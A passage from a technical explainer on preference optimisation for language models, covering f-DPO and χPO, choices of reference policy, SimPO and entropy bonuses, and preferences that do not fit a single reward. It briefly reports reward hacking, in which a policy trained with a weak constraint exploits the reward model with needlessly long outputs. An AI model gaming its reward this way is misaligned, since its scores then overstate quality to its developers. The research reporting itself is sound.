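where f is a convex function (unrelated to the loss function f in GPO). In 2023, Chaoqi Wang and co-authors extended DPO to this family under the name f-DPO.

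The derivation takes one step. Maximise the average reward minus β · D_f, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant c, so r(y) − β · f'(u(y)) = c, or

r(y) = β · f'(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c.

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, just as β log Z does in DPO. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β · f'(u(y_w)) − β · f'(u(y_l))).

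For the usual KL divergence, f(u) = u log u and f'(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO. The derivation requires f' to be undefined at u = 0, so that the optimum never gives zero probability to a response the reference can produce. If f' were defined there, the optimum could give some of these responses zero probability, and the derivative condition could fail for them.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this family to build χPO. They want the χ² divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², but its derivative u − 1 is defined at zero. Adding the KL divergence solves this, and the derivative becomes

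φ(u) = u + log u.

In code, χPO is DPO with log u replaced by φ(u), which adds u to log u, and with a limit on the size of the implicit reward gap. The added u has little effect when the ratio is small but dominates when it is large. The table shows how much more reward, in units of β, a response needs than one whose probability is unchanged (u = 1) for the optimal policy to multiply its probability by u.

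| Ratio u | KL(π, π_ref), as in DPO | KL(π_ref, π) | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9.0 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 103.6 |

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's is about e^(R/β) with the KL penalty and about 1 + R/β with χPO. When R/β = 10, these bounds are about 22,000 and 11.

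#### What χPO guarantees

The χ² divergence suits this problem because it measures how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the reward error on response y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of |e(y)| under π ≤ √[C(π) × (average of e(y)² under π_ref)],

where C(π), the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under π, equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. Penalising this divergence therefore penalises a policy in proportion to how unreliable its estimated reward may be. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this pessimism.

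Huang and colleagues turn the bound into a guarantee (Theorem 3.1). For any comparison policy π_c, and with β chosen suitably, the expected true reward of the χPO policy falls short of π_c's by at most about

B · e^(2R) · √(C(π_c)/n),

where n is the number of pairs and B bounds the implicit reward gaps. Constants and a logarithmic factor are left out. Only the coverage of π_c matters, so χPO competes with every policy that the data cover well, however badly they cover the rest. The guarantee assumes that the pairs come from π_ref, that Bradley-Terry holds, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 at R = 5, and the best β depends on a coverage that nobody knows in advance. Without Bradley-Terry, the authors prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy.

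An example from the paper shows the difference. A safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare responses have probabilities of 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a common response with a reward of 0 makes up the rest. With n pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears, and the fitted reward may then rank the bad one above the good one. When this happens with n = 100 and β = 0.1, exact DPO gives the bad rare response a probability of 0.60 and the safe one 0.40, although the safe response is the best in the data. χPO gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.93. Compared with always giving the safe response, the expected reward is 0.30 lower under DPO and 0.03 lower under χPO. Raising β to 0.2 reduces DPO's shortfall to 0.08, so part of the difference comes from using the same β for both. Huang and colleagues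 show that adding a likelihood term to DPO does not prevent this failure in this kind of example, and that the term gives no general guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

#### The experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries with three seeds. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
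| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the error. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too small, as the theory predicts, but it also regularises more strongly at any given β, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. The results show that χPO is far less sensitive than DPO to a poor choice of β or stopping point, but not that it writes better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

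## Which reference policy should be used, and can it be left out?

In most of the work described so far, the reference policy is the SFT model that training starts from, but the derivation of DPO doesn't require this. The reference enters the loss only through its log-probability gap δ_ref, so changing the reference changes only this number for each pair. Using a stronger model gives different gaps, updating the reference during training changes the gaps as training proceeds, and leaving the reference out sets them all to zero.

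The gaps also affect which pairs get the most weight at the start of training. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair has an initial weight of 0.5. With any other reference, a pair's initial weight is σ(β(δ_ref − δ)), so the largest weights go to pairs where the reference favours the preferred response more strongly than the policy does.

### A stronger fixed reference

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues retrained their two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, Mistral and Tulu 2, with stronger references. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 20.55. The other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40.

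| Model in training | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best with its own SFT model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral-v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral | Llama 3 70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral-v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 70B | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

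Mistral gained four points with the weaker reference, Mistral-v0.2, and lost almost one with the stronger, Llama 3. Tulu 2 showed the reverse pattern, and with Mistral-v0.2 as its reference its score stayed below the 8.50 it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model being trained. Mistral and Mistral-v0.2 come from the same base model, while Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Llama 3 can serve as a reference for Tulu 2 even though their tokenisers differ, because the loss depends only on the log-probability of each whole response.

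Four pairings are weak evidence for a rule about resemblance, and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points is within sampling error. Mistral's gain is clearer, but Mistral-v0.2 has the same number of parameters as the policy trained with it as the reference and scores slightly higher, so a developer who has such a model could start from it instead.

The best β in the two successful pairings was 1, a hundred times the best value for Mistral with its own SFT model as the reference. A large β usually keeps the policy close to the model being improved, but when the reference is a stronger model, moving closer to it improves the policy. At β = 10, a pair's weight is above 0.99 if the policy's gap is half a nat below the reference's, and below 0.01 if it is half a nat above, so training raises each gap to roughly the reference's level and stops. Mistral still reached 18.74 with this β, so a good part of the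 gain probably comes from imitating the reference.

### Using the trained policy as the next reference

A developer without a stronger model to use as the reference can make one by running DPO once. Liu and colleagues took their best DPO-trained Mistral, which scored 16.24, and used it as the reference to train the original SFT model again. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1 and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the four other values of β, so the second run added practically nothing.

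*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turns the same procedure into a method and reports better results. It argues that the reference adjusts the weights of the training data. Suppose the first run ended with a margin of 40 on one pair and −20 on another. With β = 0.05 in the second run, the first pair starts at a weight of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and the second at σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned, and gives much less weight to pairs that it could not fit, whether because they were difficult or mislabeled.

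Pan and colleagues tested this on four models, with a separate search for β and the learning rate in each case. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In half of the experiments, the first run used SimPO, a loss with no reference policy.

| Model | DPO | Second run after DPO | SimPO | Second run after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
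| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The average gain is 2.5 points. Longer training does not explain the gain, since two epochs of ordinary DPO, which require the same compute, reached only 11.0% and 35.2% on the two Llama models.

A smaller effective β doesn't account for it either. If both runs reached their optima, the first would shift each gap by the reward difference divided by β₁, and the second would add the same difference divided by β₂. The two runs together would equal a single run from the SFT reference with a coefficient β given by

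1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

For the Llama base model, the tuned values were 0.005 and 0.05, which combine to 0.0045. At the optimum, the second run would change the margins by only 10%. The benefit must therefore come from the path training takes, which fits the reweighting explanation.

The direct evidence for reweighting is weaker. Pan and colleagues found higher average weights at the end of the second run and interpreted them as better use of the data. But the new reference has larger gaps than the SFT model, which raises the weights by construction. They also split a dataset in half, trained a reference on each half, and compared both references on each half. The reference trained on that half did better, by 1.0 point on one half and 0.3 on the other.

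### A reference that moves during training

Instead of waiting for a run to finish, developers can update the reference as they go. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, describe two ways to do so. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every fixed number of steps. A soft update blends them after every step:

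reference weights ← α · (policy weights) + (1 − α) · (old reference weights).

Averaging weights works here because both networks started from the same parameters. Setting α to 0 recovers the usual fixed reference.

They wanted to reduce over-optimisation. As the margin on a pair grows, the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss both shrink. They suspect this makes it hard for a policy to recover once it has begun to lose probability on the recorded responses. Updating the reference policy resets the margin to zero and restores the gradient to full strength. On a small artificial problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced this shift. However, the reference affects only the weight of each pair's gradient, not its direction, so updating the reference cannot by itself stop a pair from displacing probability.

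Each hard update also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. If training reached its optimum between updates, every phase would add another reward difference divided by β. Ten phases at β = 0.05 would end where a single run at β = 0.005 ends, and with unlimited phases the distance from the SFT model would have no limit. IPO's ceiling on the margin rises with each update in the same way.

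Frequent soft updates go further. In steady training, the reference trails the policy by (1 − α)/α of one step's movement, which is two thirds of a step at α = 0.6, a setting that did well in the experiments. The margin h then stays near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5, so only the learning-rate schedule and the end of training stop the policy from moving further. Pan and colleagues also point out that frequent updates make the pair weights more uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gentler variant that blends the policy's weights into the reference only once every fixed number of steps.

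Gorbatovski and colleagues compared moving and fixed references on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and KTO on dialogue and summarisation. GPT-4 judged 500 responses per setting. Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of 18 settings, and soft updates did so in 10 of 18. Among 2.8-billion-parameter policies far from the SFT model, those with moving references received better ratings than those with fixed references at the same KL divergence from that model. The advantage of moving references was much larger for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2, again adjusted for length.

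| Model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

DPO and IPO reach almost the same score on the instruct model with soft updates, as expected, since the two losses behave similarly near h = 0.

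Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference figures from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose set-up they copied, and did not rerun them. In the later comparison of eight losses led by the same two researchers, ordinary DPO and IPO reached 26.8% and 28.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after careful tuning. The two studies' set-ups differ, but those scores are so close to the ones in the table that much of the apparent gain on base models may come from tuning β and the learning rate.

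### Several references at once

Different models have different strengths, so it is natural to penalise the policy for leaving any of them. Give reference k a weight α_k, with the weights adding up to 1. The combined penalty simplifies:

the sum over k of α_k · KL(π, π_k) = KL(π, π_mix) − log C,

where π_mix(y) is the product of the π_k(y), each raised to the power α_k, divided by the constant C that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from collecting the logarithms under one average. Several references thus amount to a single one, whose gap on each pair is the weighted average of the separate gaps. With equal weights, gaps of 10 and −30 give a δ_ref of −10.

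Multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO) starts from this penalty but, as Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, describe it, uses a bound in place of the exact solution. The bound leads to a weighted harmonic mean,

π_mix(y) = 1 / [the sum over k of α_k / π_k(y)].

For long responses, the harmonic mean depends almost entirely on whichever reference model assigns the text the lowest probability. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −200 and −260, the harmonic mean has a log-probability of about −259, whereas the exact solution gives −230 before normalisation. A related method, MDPO, takes a weighted average of the separate DPO losses instead of mixing the probabilities.

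MRPO's developers proposed weighting each reference in proportion to the size of its gap on the pair, so that models which distinguish sharply between the responses count for more. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this sets the weights on the same labeled pair used for training. The objection is weaker than they suggest, since the size of a gap is the same whichever response won. But a large gap can favor the losing response. Wu and Echarghaoui's alternatives include weighting each reference by its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, and choosing one reference at a time by Thompson sampling, which picks each one in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best.

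The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 pairs, with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All the new weighting schemes beat the original one. But on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with a single reference did better than every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, where responses are longer, the original scheme broke down numerically within five batches, and only the accuracy-weighted version of MDPO did slightly better than single references.

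Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check on grammatical coherence, and that the choice of reference matters little. But they measure ranking accuracy, with log-probabilities divided by length. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the choice of reference changed the judged quality of Mistral's responses by several points. Ranking accuracy can miss such differences, so Wu and Echarghaoui's result is stronger evidence against combining references than against choosing one with care.

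### Two anchors: the initial and the current policy

Online reinforcement learning already uses two reference points. The KL penalty holds the policy near the initial model π₀, while PPO's clipping limits how far each update can move it from the current policy π_t. As training proceeds, these two regions drift apart and the policy has to stay where they overlap. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, replace both restrictions with one penalty:

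β · [α · KL(π, π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π, π_t)].

By the same algebra as before, this is a single KL penalty towards a mixture proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). The best next policy is that mixture multiplied by exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the response's reward minus the average reward for the prompt.

To approach this policy without reinforcement learning, He and colleagues sample responses from π_t and fine-tune on them, giving each response the weight

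(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α · exp(A/β).

The first factor shrinks for responses that have become much more likely than they were under the initial model, and the second grows with the reward. The weights are capped at 20 to keep a few responses from dominating. The cap has a large effect. The test that varied α used β = 0.05 and advantages scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the first factor is close to 1, every response with an advantage above 0.15 hits the cap, and every one below −0.15 has a weight under 0.05. The method then comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the better half of the samples.

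The second anchor affects the route more than the destination. Once training settles, π_t and the new policy are the same, and the formula for the best next policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(A/(αβ)).

This is the usual RLHF optimum with αβ in place of β. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the effective coefficient is 0.005. At α = 0, nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. As expected, He and colleagues found that rewards and response lengths rose together as they lowered α. At α = 0, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which had no end-of-sequence token.

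For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, He and colleagues' method had an average win rate of 92.4% against the initial model across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the best reinforcement-learning baseline. Most of the difference comes from summarisation, where the win rates were 98.3% and 83.0%. On harmlessness the two methods were nearly level, at 85.8% and 85.5%. He and colleagues also report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but the comparison favours their method because they measure its divergence partly from the current policy and the baselines' divergence from the initial one.

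### No reference means an entropy bonus

The simplest way to remove the reference from DPO is to set δ_ref to zero, which leaves −log σ(βδ). A reference policy that gives every response the same probability has exactly this effect. If there are N possible responses, each with probability 1/N, then

KL(π, uniform) = average of log [π(y) · N] = log N − H(π),

where H(π), the entropy, is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses. Since log N is constant, the RLHF objective becomes

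J(π) = average reward + β · H(π).

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its optimum is π(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so for any two responses δ is the reward difference divided by β. The reference policy no longer affects the ranking, and a higher-reward response is always more likely than a lower-reward one. In the three-response example at β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas optimizing with the original reference gives 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

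For real text, the exact optimum without a reference policy would put most of its probability on gibberish unless β were very small. Suppose that one in 10^300 possible strings is a sensible response with a reward of 5, and that all the others have a reward of 0. Sensible responses get more than half of the probability only if e^(5/β) exceeds 10^300, which requires β to be below about 0.007. A trained reference policy already gives gibberish very little probability. Methods without one depend on starting from a good model and stopping training long before the optimum.

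Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference policy by changing only that part of the loss. They also tried a third version, whose reference is a language model given the response but not the prompt. They used the best β for each version.

| Training of the Mistral model | β | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
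| DPO, SFT reference | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Removing the reference policy lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the outputs, even though ranking accuracy was the highest of all. Liu and colleagues explain the very large β by saying that high entropy helps prevent degeneration. The shape of the loss suggests another reason. At β = 100, the loss gives almost no weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly and pushes the others only until their order flips, which maximises the number of correct rankings. But preferred responses tend to be longer and so have lower total log-probabilities, and the easiest way to correct their ranking is to make long texts more likely.

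### What takes the reference's place

Losses designed to work without a reference add something else to prevent this. In the table, ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token, log π(y) divided by the number of tokens. The odds in ORPO are p/(1 − p), where p = exp(ℓ(y)) is a typical token probability.

| Method | Loss on a pair | Replacement for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference optimisation | −log σ(βδ) − λ log π(y_w) | a likelihood term on the preferred response |
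| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | −ℓ(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)) | a likelihood term and length normalisation |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | −log σ(βℓ(y_w) − βℓ(y_l) − γ) | length normalisation and a target margin γ |

Contrastive preference optimisation was developed for machine translation and is unrelated to the constrained method with the same abbreviation. Its likelihood term ties the policy to the preferred responses in the data instead of to a reference model. ORPO makes this term the main part of the loss, so developers can apply ORPO to a model that has not had supervised fine-tuning. *RainbowPO* (2024) traces SimPO's lack of a reference policy to contrastive preference optimisation and its length normalisation to ORPO, and treats the margin as SimPO's addition.

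A small increase in the average log-probability ℓ(y) raises the log odds by 1/(1 − p) times as much, which is 2.5 times at p = 0.6. The comparison term in ORPO can therefore have a slope similar to the one in SimPO, for which Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5.

These values of β are much larger than DPO's, but they multiply an average log-probability instead of a sum. If both responses have 250 tokens, SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1 is identical to DPO with β = 0.01 and a δ_ref of 100 on every pair. SimPO thus replaces DPO's reference term with a constant, and the weight on a pair falls to a half when the preferred response leads by 0.4 in log-probability per token.

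Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four models, tuning each one. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| Contrastive | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
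| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | – | – |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% | – | – |

SimPO removes the reference and also normalises by length, so its lead over DPO does not show that removing the reference helps. Without length normalisation, SimPO falls well below DPO, which agrees with the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues. The reference in DPO already partly corrects for length, because a long response has a low probability under both models and the ratio removes much of the effect. Developers can also keep the reference and normalise by length, by dividing DPO's log-ratios by length. Wu and Echarghaoui did this in all their experiments, citing earlier evidence that it works better than plain DPO.

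Later comparisons are less favourable to SimPO. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it beat DPO by 10 points on the Qwen base model but fell slightly behind on both instruct models. They point to differences in response length within each pair, which averaged 47% in the dataset for base models but only 22% to 30% in the pairs sampled from the instruct models, leaving less for length normalisation to correct. He and colleagues found SimPO five points ahead of DPO on helpfulness but almost ten points behind on harmlessness. ORPO's published advantage over the Zephyr model depended on Zephyr's β of 0.1. With β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.25 to ORPO's 14.7 in a comparable setting.

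In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%. The memory saving disappears if developers compute the reference's log-probabilities once before training, which is possible whenever the reference is fixed. The researchers also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. They attribute the model's small divergence from the SFT model to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models.

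### Why the entropy bonus fails online

If SimPO is close to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the online version of that method should work too. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested this on Reddit summaries. They derived the same equivalence and stressed that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from it. They trained Pythia models with a reward model and RLOO, once with a KL penalty and once with an entropy bonus divided by response length.

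At a learning rate of 10^(−6), where the KL penalty works well, every model with an entropy bonus soon over-optimised. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably but did equally well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended up below its SFT starting point at every setting, even at a twentieth of the rate. The 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the smallest one.

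The KL penalty discourages drift because it grows as a policy's responses become less like those of the reference policy, whereas the entropy bonus rewards drift because it grows as the sampled responses become less probable. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model, which supports this explanation, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Tighter clipping didn't help either. These are single runs on one task, so the difference between model sizes may be due to chance, though the contrast with the KL penalty is large.

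Offline training gives no such bonus, because the policy does not sample during training. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed margin also stands in for the reference's gaps, which stayed within a narrow range in their DPO run. But they plotted averages over whole batches, which hide the variation between pairs. In the Llama model that Yang and colleagues measured, individual gaps varied by tens of nats. A constant cannot reproduce that variation, but it also removes the gaps that favour rejected responses, which may be an advantage.

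### Current practice and the choice between references

A frozen SFT model remains the usual reference for DPO, which according to Pan and colleagues is now part of the training of many open models, including DeepSeek LLM, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. β = 0.1 also remains in use, for instance in sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but careful searches tend to find smaller values. With SFT references, Pan and colleagues chose 0.005 for both of their base models, and 0.05 and 0.01 for the instruct models. When the reference was a policy trained with DPO or SimPO, the best values rose to between 0.05 and 0.2, consistent with the earlier experiments, where a larger β also suited stronger references. In some other settings, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, researchers have dropped the reference penalty altogether, according to He and colleagues.

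| Reference | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed SFT model | simple and well tested; its log-probabilities need computing only once | passes on its rankings; needs its own search for β |
| Stronger related model | gained four points for Mistral | an unsuitable one does harm; starting from the stronger model may be easier |
| Policy from a first run | gained 2.5 points on average with no new data | doubles the training cost; one earlier test found no gain |
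| Moving reference | large gains over published baselines | the tie to the SFT model loosens with each update; good tuning may achieve as much |
| Several references | can combine different models in principle | a single reference usually did better; numerical failures |
| Initial and current policy | strong results in online training | needs fresh samples; a very small α invites reward hacking |
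| None, with length normalisation | saves time and memory; does well offline when response lengths vary | unstable online; results depend on the learning rate and data |

For a first offline run, the evidence favours a fixed SFT reference, log-ratios divided by response length, and a search over β and the learning rate. SimPO is a sensible second candidate when paired responses differ greatly in length. In online training, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, so some constraint that keeps it close to the initial model is worth its drawbacks.

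## What is learned when preferences do not fit a single reward?

RLHF and DPO assign each response to a prompt a single reward, whichever reference policy they use. People's preferences may not fit any set of rewards. When they don't, the trained policy depends on which comparisons the developers happened to collect.

### Log-odds that must cancel

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B). Going around three responses, the rewards cancel:

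[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

The log-odds around any three responses must therefore sum to zero, whatever the rewards are.

Cyclic preferences break this rule, and they can arise in a group even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is 2.08 rather than 0.

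Preferences with a clear order can also fail to fit a single reward. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, each preference has log-odds of 1.10. The Bradley-Terry model then requires log-odds of 2.20 between A and C, or 90% preferring A. If only 75% prefer A to C, the majority still ranks them A, B, C, but the log-odds between A and C are 1.10 instead of 2.20. When all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards predict 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C. These rewards rank every pair correctly but get the strength of each preference wrong. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin between A and C is therefore 15.1, whereas the true log-odds for that pair would give 11.0.

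### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues turn this sum into a measure of how badly preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Write f(y, y') for the true log-odds of preferring y to y'. The triangle-curl is

I = the average of [f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)]²,

over three responses drawn independently from μ. Squaring keeps positive and negative sums from cancelling.

Their Theorem 7 states that I is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the model holds, the reward differences around any triangle cancel, so I is zero. Conversely, if every triangle sum is zero, then f(y, y') = f(y, u) − f(y', u) for any third response u, so each response's log-odds against u serve as its reward. Averaging these log-odds over u gives a reward that does not depend on the choice of u, and this is the score that ΨPO assigns when Ψ is the log-odds.

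Theorem 9 connects the triangle-curl to the best available reward's excess loss over an ideal predictor:

(δ²/6) · I ≤ excess loss ≤ (approximation error)/8 + I/24.

The approximation error measures how closely the network can match the average log-odds just described. The lower bound holds only if all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

In the cycle above, with the three responses equally common in the data, three random draws are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is 2.08² × 2/9 ≈ 0.96. By symmetry, the best rewards are all equal. Their excess loss is 0.038, which is within the bounds of 0.018 and 0.040.

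A larger network shrinks only the approximation error. Wills and colleagues prove this for networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component, and show that *I* keeps the excess loss above a fixed floor if the network's scores are bounded and no preference is close to unanimous. For a finite set of responses, the floor exists even without bounded scores, and the bound only helps determine how high it is. This error remains even if the network can express every reward, unlike the error that arises when a policy network is too limited to express the right one.

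The cycle also means that a lower DPO loss does not always bring higher contextual preference accuracy. The loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. This counts as a tie on every pair, so the accuracy on pairs of different responses is 0.5. The ranking A, B, C would score 0.56 because it agrees with the majority on two of the three pairs.

The definition excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating I from real data to future work, so nobody can yet use their theory to determine how large the error is for an actual chat dataset.

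### Richer representations move the error

A reward model usually turns each response into a vector of features, called an embedding, and then turns that vector into a number. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises because responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no rewards can match, even after the embedding has merged those responses.

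The two-thirds cycle illustrates this. If the embedding gives A and C the same features, the model must predict 50% for that pair, although two thirds of people prefer C. If the embedding separates all three responses, this problem disappears and the cycle becomes visible.

When A and C are merged, the merged response beats B two thirds of the time in one case and one third in the other, so it ties with B on average. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.038. When all three responses are separate, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038. The finer embedding therefore moves the error from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without changing the total.

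Dong and colleagues also argue that a representation can be too rich, because the lower bounds on the two parts of the error move in opposite directions. In experiments on synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the agreement cost rose with the embedding's dimension, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But a finer embedding that keeps all the old features can express every reward the coarser one could, so the total cannot rise if the final layer can compute any function and training finds the optimum. The intermediate minimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or the limits their theorem places on the rewards. Their decomposition shows where the error arises, but it is not a reason to prefer a cruder reward model.

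### What the logistic loss returns

If no rewards fit, training settles on a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show exactly which one. Up to a constant, the logistic loss equals

the average of KL(true preference probability, predicted probability) over the pairs in the data.

The loss thus weights each pair by how often the data contain it, and rewards fit common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

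They tested this on two versions of synthetic preferences among 16 items. The first fitted the Bradley-Terry model, and the second was altered so that it did not but still had the same best-fitting rewards. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards came close to the target in both versions, but the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first and 6.6 in the second.

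Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when developers draw the preferred response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draw the rejected response from another, p₋. The reward is then log [p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. For example, suppose a strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the strong model's response always counts as the winner. A then beats C 36 times as often as C beats A, which matches a reward difference of log 36. This reward only measures which model probably wrote the response, so a perfect fit doesn't show that higher-reward responses are better. If someone instead creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

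#### Changing the data changes the winner

When both responses in a pair are sampled independently from a distribution μ, the rewards behind RLHF, DPO and IPO all rank responses by their win rate against μ, which voting theorists call the Borda count. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this ranking is the same for every μ. Otherwise, changing μ can change which response ranks first.

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both others and there is no cycle, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to 1.99. A's win rate minus B's is 0.05 − 0.35 · μ(C), where μ(C) is C's share of the data, so A leads B only if that share is less than a seventh. The table gives the optimal policies for a uniform reference at β = 0.1, with probabilities in the order A, B, C.

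| Data distribution μ | Win rates | RLHF and DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
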